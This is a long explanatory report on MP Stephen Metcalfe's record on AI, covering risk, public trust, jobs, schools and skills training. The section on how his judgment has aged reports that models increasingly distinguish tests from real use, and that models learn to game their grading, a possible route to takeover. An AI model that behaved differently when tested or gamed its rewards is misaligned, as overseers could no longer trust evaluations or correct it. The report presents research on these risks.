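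At the end of the session Metcalfe returned to his January claim that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent, now presenting it as something people had said over the years. He asked whether it was still true and whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought sentience extremely unlikely and also irrelevant, since a person killed by a robot would not care whether it was sentient. But he said that developers knew how to make machines intelligent, in the sense of achieving goals in an uncertain environment, and that some very capable people in the field thought human-level AI possible within the decade. Metcalfe did not argue and had become less certain since January, though in the same session he still described AI as a tool, a means to an end.

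### How his judgment has aged

The summit led to an international scientific review of advanced AI, which became the *International AI Safety Report* under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition, in January 2025, found experts divided on whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to need attention. The second edition, in February 2026, judged that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss of control. It also reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, an early and much milder form of what Cohen had warned Metcalfe about. This behaviour makes the tests less reliable.

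In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed a claim by the AI company Anthropic that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. A month later Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His reason, similar to Cohen's, was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

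Other experts remain closer to Metcalfe's view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control of AI as they have with earlier powerful technologies. Their case depends more on how much power people choose to give the models than on the models' limits.

Metcalfe was right about the systems of January 2023, but Cohen had already agreed that people could switch those off. "Unrealistic" now looks much weaker as a judgment of what later systems might do. Researchers still disagree about the danger, but METR's reassurance depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, which are growing.

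### Public awareness and trust

At the November hearing Metcalfe also asked whether people should have a right to know when AI is being used on them, or whether that was like having to tell them that someone had used a tool. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, said the department had not thought deeply about this. He added that AI was often a hidden layer in a product, and that customers mainly needed to know they could trust the results. This was a strange answer from a department whose white paper had made transparency one of its five principles. It is also hard to see how the rejected borrower could challenge the bank's model without knowing it existed.

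Greg Clark had earlier asked Mian whether the Electoral Commission had the powers it needed to stop deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) from disrupting an election, and Mian could not tell him. A week later, Metcalfe put his related question about public awareness and misleading content to Saqib Bhatti during a Commons exchange on election interference.

Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange shows that, after his remark about the summit's coverage, Bhatti called the government's approach pragmatic and proportionate, and said that the Bletchley declaration offered a great opportunity to benefit from AI while being wary of the risks. He did not mention a public information campaign, labels on AI-generated content or anything else that would help a voter judge a suspicious video, and news coverage of a summit about the most advanced models is a poor substitute for such measures.

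Awareness can also do harm if it only makes people suspicious. Once people know that any recording might be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one, which the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron have called the "liar's dividend". Voters therefore need a way to check what is real as well as a warning about fakes. Metcalfe seems to have recognised this need by February 2024, when he asked Bhatti about a body to filter information.

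He tended to attribute public fear of AI to a lack of understanding. His notice of the 2022 panel presented transparency as a way to "demystify the technology", and in February 2023 he asked Shadbolt whether people needed to understand data better so that they did not give its risks too much credibility. Survey evidence suggests that many people want more than explanation. In a survey of about 3,500 UK residents that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in an earlier survey. Two-thirds said they had come across harm from AI at least a few times, most often false information, which supports the concern Metcalfe raised with Bhatti.

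In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. This is close to Metcalfe's instinct that someone should be able to shut an AI system down, but respondents wanted public authorities to have that power. People may not behave as they tell a pollster they would, however, and a law might reassure them less in practice.

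## Jobs, skills and science education

Metcalfe's earliest concern about AI was its effect on work. He started the all-party group after hearing talk of machines replacing people, and later wrote about the subject for *The House*, a magazine for parliamentarians. The article is undated, but the PoliticsHome website lists it between pieces from early 2018 and July 2019, so it probably appeared in that period.

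In *The UK must be prepared for the impact of AI*, Metcalfe wrote that pessimists feared half of today's jobs might vanish by 2050, leaving mass unemployment and greater inequality. Optimists expected AI to create new industries and free people for things machines do badly, such as caring for one another. He thought the reality "lies somewhere between the two".

That is a safe forecast, because almost any outcome would fall between them. Metcalfe was firmer about what the country should do. He wanted all citizens to know that change was coming, to have the skills to adapt to it, and to get support in finding new ways to be "productive and rewarded members of society". He did not explain what form this support would take, but it goes well beyond offering courses, since a fifty-year-old who has lost their job may need an income while retraining.

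### Horses and the combustion engine

By 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT, Metcalfe was closer to the optimists. He told the Science and Technology Committee's first witnesses that AI had so far augmented people's work, and asked for specific examples of it replacing anyone. Michael Cohen, the Oxford researcher who also warned the committee about superhuman AI, had none, but pointed to what happened to horses after the invention of the combustion engine. Metcalfe objected that this was only transport. When Cohen replied that transport was all horses could do, Metcalfe said that people are "a bit more flexible".

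Cohen agreed that flexibility probably explained why AI had not yet replaced people, since it could not do everything they do. But he did not expect much "gradual encroachment". If he was right, the fact that AI had not replaced people in the past six years was weak evidence about the next six. A flexible worker can move to another task only while there is one that a machine can't do better or more cheaply. Victorian railways, for example, increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. The number of horses collapsed only once motor vehicles could do that work too.

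Greg Clark then asked Michael Osborne whether augmentation was just a temporary stage. Osborne accepted that it might be, and gave an example of the kind Metcalfe wanted. In 2013 he and a colleague had put the chance of automating fashion models' work at 98%. People laughed, but brands were now paying for digital models. Osborne also supported Metcalfe's side of the argument, recalling that Geoffrey Hinton had forecast in 2016 that radiologists would be out of a job within six years, yet they were still working.

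Metcalfe had probably heard another example over a year earlier, on a panel about AI and work that he closed as chair of the all-party group. The discussion seems to have taken place in autumn 2021. The New Statesman's undated account, *AI and automation*, quotes Huw Kwon of the IT company Cognizant as saying that credit card offers and mortgage decisions were "almost entirely automated". Bank staff used to make many of those decisions. Automation often removes a task but leaves the job in place, so looking only for occupations that AI has eliminated misses much of its effect.

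Augmentation is not always good for workers either. Dora Meredith of the Institute for the Future of Work told the same panel that gig economy practices, in which software manages people with little human supervision, were spreading to other sectors. The Pissarides Review, a £1.8 million research project led by the Nobel-winning economist Christopher Pissarides, found that workplace technology was having a cumulative effect on workers' health and wellbeing, according to Warwick Business School. It also found huge regional differences in how far employers had adopted AI.

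Stephen Metcalfe had a good opportunity to find out whether AI helps warehouse staff or makes them work harder when he visited Amazon's site in Tilbury for the all-party group. In an undated notice of the visit, he called Amazon a large local employer, praised it for investing its profits in AI, and admired a control system that could deliver over a million parcels a day from the site. He did not mention the number of jobs, the pace of work or staff training, but the notice is only a few sentences long and he may have asked about all three during the visit.

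### British jobs since ChatGPT

Companies had barely begun to use chatbots when Metcalfe said that AI was not yet replacing workers. In October 2025 Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, compared British firms whose staff did a lot of work that language models can do with firms whose staff did less of it. Between 2021 and 2025 the more exposed firms cut total employment by 4.5% and junior positions by 5.8%. Three Stanford economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, had found a similar pattern in American payroll records that August. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of their older colleagues had held up.

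In January 2026 Morgan Stanley reported that British companies using AI for at least a year estimated that it had caused net job losses of 8% over twelve months, the highest among five large economies. The survey covered only five industries, and companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

There are other explanations for the shortage of junior jobs. The job site Adzuna counted 32% fewer entry-level vacancies in May 2025 than in November 2022, but interest rates rose over much of that period, and in April 2025 the government raised employers' national insurance and the minimum wage. Klein Teeselink's comparison partly addresses this, because all the firms faced the same taxes and interest rates. It is less helpful if the exposed firms had hired too many people during the pandemic.

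Unemployment was a little over 5% at the end of 2025, so Metcalfe's forecast of an outcome between the two extremes still holds. His distinction between augmenting and replacing people has held up less well. AI that helps a solicitor draft contracts augments her work, but her firm may then hire one trainee instead of two. The trainee who misses out also loses the chance to learn the trade, and Metcalfe's argument from flexibility depends on people having had that chance.

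### AI in schools and AI for everyone

Metcalfe's fullest statement on education was *We must reshape the national education system to accommodate AI skills*, published in *The House* on 15 July 2019, after the all-party group had held an evidence meeting on the subject that March. He wrote that pupils did not all have to become skilled programmers, "much as not every car-driver needs to be a mechanic", but that they would all need some idea of what AI can do and, more importantly, what it can't.

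This is his best idea about education, and it is still a good one now that AI can write much of the code that pupils were then learning to write. Schools could also teach and test it. A fourteen-year-old can learn that a chatbot may invent a convincing source, and how to check. AI's limits keep changing, so a list of things it cannot do would be out of date before the pupil left school, but habits of checking would last longer.

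Metcalfe also thought that AI could ease at least five problems in education:

- the excessive workload of teachers;
- teaching that treats all students alike, where AI could offer more flexible routes;
- the way schools assess students;
- the lack of shared insights between education systems;
- low social mobility and uneven provision.

He also listed downsides, including bias and discrimination, the misuse of data, problems of understanding and adaptability, and the likelihood that only wealthier people would have access. He concluded that the benefits would "far outweigh the downsides", but did not assess how serious any of the downsides were. The risk of unequal access particularly weakens his case, because a tutoring program that only better-off families can buy would reduce social mobility.

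Researchers have since tested some of these hopes. In a trial by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that runs trials in English schools, science teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time planning lessons, a welcome but small saving of about 25 minutes a week. The evidence on learning is more mixed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, but in an exam without it they did 17% worse than classmates who had never used it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

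In a September 2020 *New Statesman* article, Metcalfe described families who had only days to get used to online lessons during the pandemic. How well they managed depended on their equipment, whether the child had somewhere to work, and how well the parents understood the software. He therefore argued that an education in AI that reached all citizens was indispensable. This argument applies to the parents' understanding, but education would not provide a laptop to a child who lacked one. He also noted that businesses lacked staff who could repair AI systems, and pointed to a government programme that trained students from other subjects in AI and data science. It is the only existing training scheme he cited in these three articles.

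Closing the *New Statesman* panel, Metcalfe called for a new approach to education, so that people would know how AI systems used their data and students' courses would prepare them for future jobs. Gina Neff of Cambridge had earlier called more specifically for frontline NHS clinical staff to understand what they can and cannot conclude from an automated result, because patients' safety would depend on it.

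Metcalfe's most precise question about training concerned civil servants. On 13 December 2023, Sarah Munby told the Science and Technology Committee that about 120 of the technology department's roughly 2,000 staff worked in dedicated AI teams. Metcalfe asked what training "the other 94%" received, arguing that everyone in the department responsible for AI should know something about it. Munby said that every civil servant was due to receive seven hours of data-related training that year, and that the department also offered apprenticeships, some at postgraduate level. Michelle Donelan added that it was bringing in outside experts and sending officials out into industry. Of these measures, only the seven hours of training applied to everyone, and it covered data in general rather than AI specifically.

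### Campaigning for science and engineering

Most of Metcalfe's practical work on skills had little to do with AI. In November 2017 he became the government's envoy for the Year of Engineering, a campaign that ran through 2018. The Engineering Council's *New Government Envoy for the Year of Engineering announced* (2017) describes the envoy as an adviser who would work with industry and government on the skills gap. The campaign aimed to give young people a million direct experiences of engineering, such as workshops, factory tours and meetings with engineers.

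In *We must remind people that engineering is an integral part of our lives*, written early in the campaign, Metcalfe asked fellow MPs to connect schools with local employers. Donelan, whose engineering festival drew 3,000 schoolchildren, had already done so. Metcalfe wanted to diversify the engineering workforce, which was 91% male and 94% white. In December 2017, according to Parallel Parliament, he asked the skills minister, Anne Milton, for a meeting about changing young women's perception of engineering. His article mentions AI only as one of the fields in which engineers work.

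He also chaired the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee, an all-party group despite its name. According to the Campaign for Science and Engineering, he already held the post when he won the science committee chair in October 2016. The group's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) still lists him as chairman. The group publishes a quarterly magazine, *Science in Parliament*. As chairman, Metcalfe promoted its annual competition, STEM for BRITAIN, in which early-career researchers present posters of their work to MPs. A week before his 2019 article on AI and schools appeared, the group discussed STEM education and skills with speakers from engineering and the pharmaceutical industry.

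As chair of the science committee, he made skills a priority. In *Stephen Metcalfe MP*, an early 2017 interview with Tom Ireland, he said of the skills gap that "the time for talk is over". He wanted to find out what worked and do more of it. He also praised the committee's report on robotics and AI, which had found that the government had no strategy for the skills people would need as AI spread. He had not worked on the report, since he was not a member of the committee during the inquiry and became chair a week after the report was published.

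The report on skills from his own committee, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, was *Industrial Strategy* (2017), which dealt with science and engineering in general. It listed two dozen schemes to interest young people in STEM and recommended that ministers identify the best and consider expanding them. The committee had good reason to ask for evidence, because the Royal Academy of Engineering had found that more than 600 organisations ran such schemes, yet overall they had not persuaded more young people to study the subjects. The committee had also begun a fuller inquiry into the skills gap, but the 2017 election ended it.

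Seven months after that report, Metcalfe became envoy for another similar campaign. Its headline target of a million experiences measured the amount of activity, so it could be met even if no more pupils chose physics. More engineers would help Britain to build AI, but they would do less for the ordinary driver in Metcalfe's comparison, who needs to know what the car can and cannot do.

### Who would teach and who would pay

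The most detailed programme with Metcalfe's name on it is in *Learning to Learn*, a report by Niki Iliadis (2018) that the Big Innovation Centre produced with backing from KPMG. Metcalfe signed a foreword to it in October 2018. Iliadis recommended training teachers to use AI, adding its ethical implications to STEM lessons, giving every school a fast internet connection and using the National Retraining Scheme to teach adults how to keep learning. Metcalfe urged policymakers, educators and employers to act on the recommendations, which were not costed. Ministers merged the retraining scheme into another fund two years later.

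His own articles are vaguer. He had a clear idea of what everyone should learn about AI, but did not say which teachers would teach it, in which lessons, or what schools should drop to make room. He gave even less detail about adult learning and did not say whether the state, employers or workers would pay for it. Neil Duncan-Jordan, a Labour MP elected in 2024, did raise the question of money in the Commons debate *Societal Impact of AI*, arguing that sharing AI's benefits would require radical changes to taxation and welfare.

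Government policy has since moved towards Metcalfe's view of schools. In November 2025, after an independent review of the curriculum in England, ministers said they would replace the computer science GCSE with a broader one in computing and explore a qualification in data science and AI for older pupils. Schools are due to start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028, about nine years after his article. In January 2026 ministers also promised AI tutoring tools for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. These would address his worry about access, provided that they give hints rather than answers.

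In June 2025 the government set a target of training 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030, and in January 2026 it raised the target to 10 million. Technology companies provide many of the courses, which are free and in some cases take less than twenty minutes. A course that short can teach an office worker to get better answers from a chatbot, but it does not replace the support Metcalfe had wanted for people who need a new way to earn a living.
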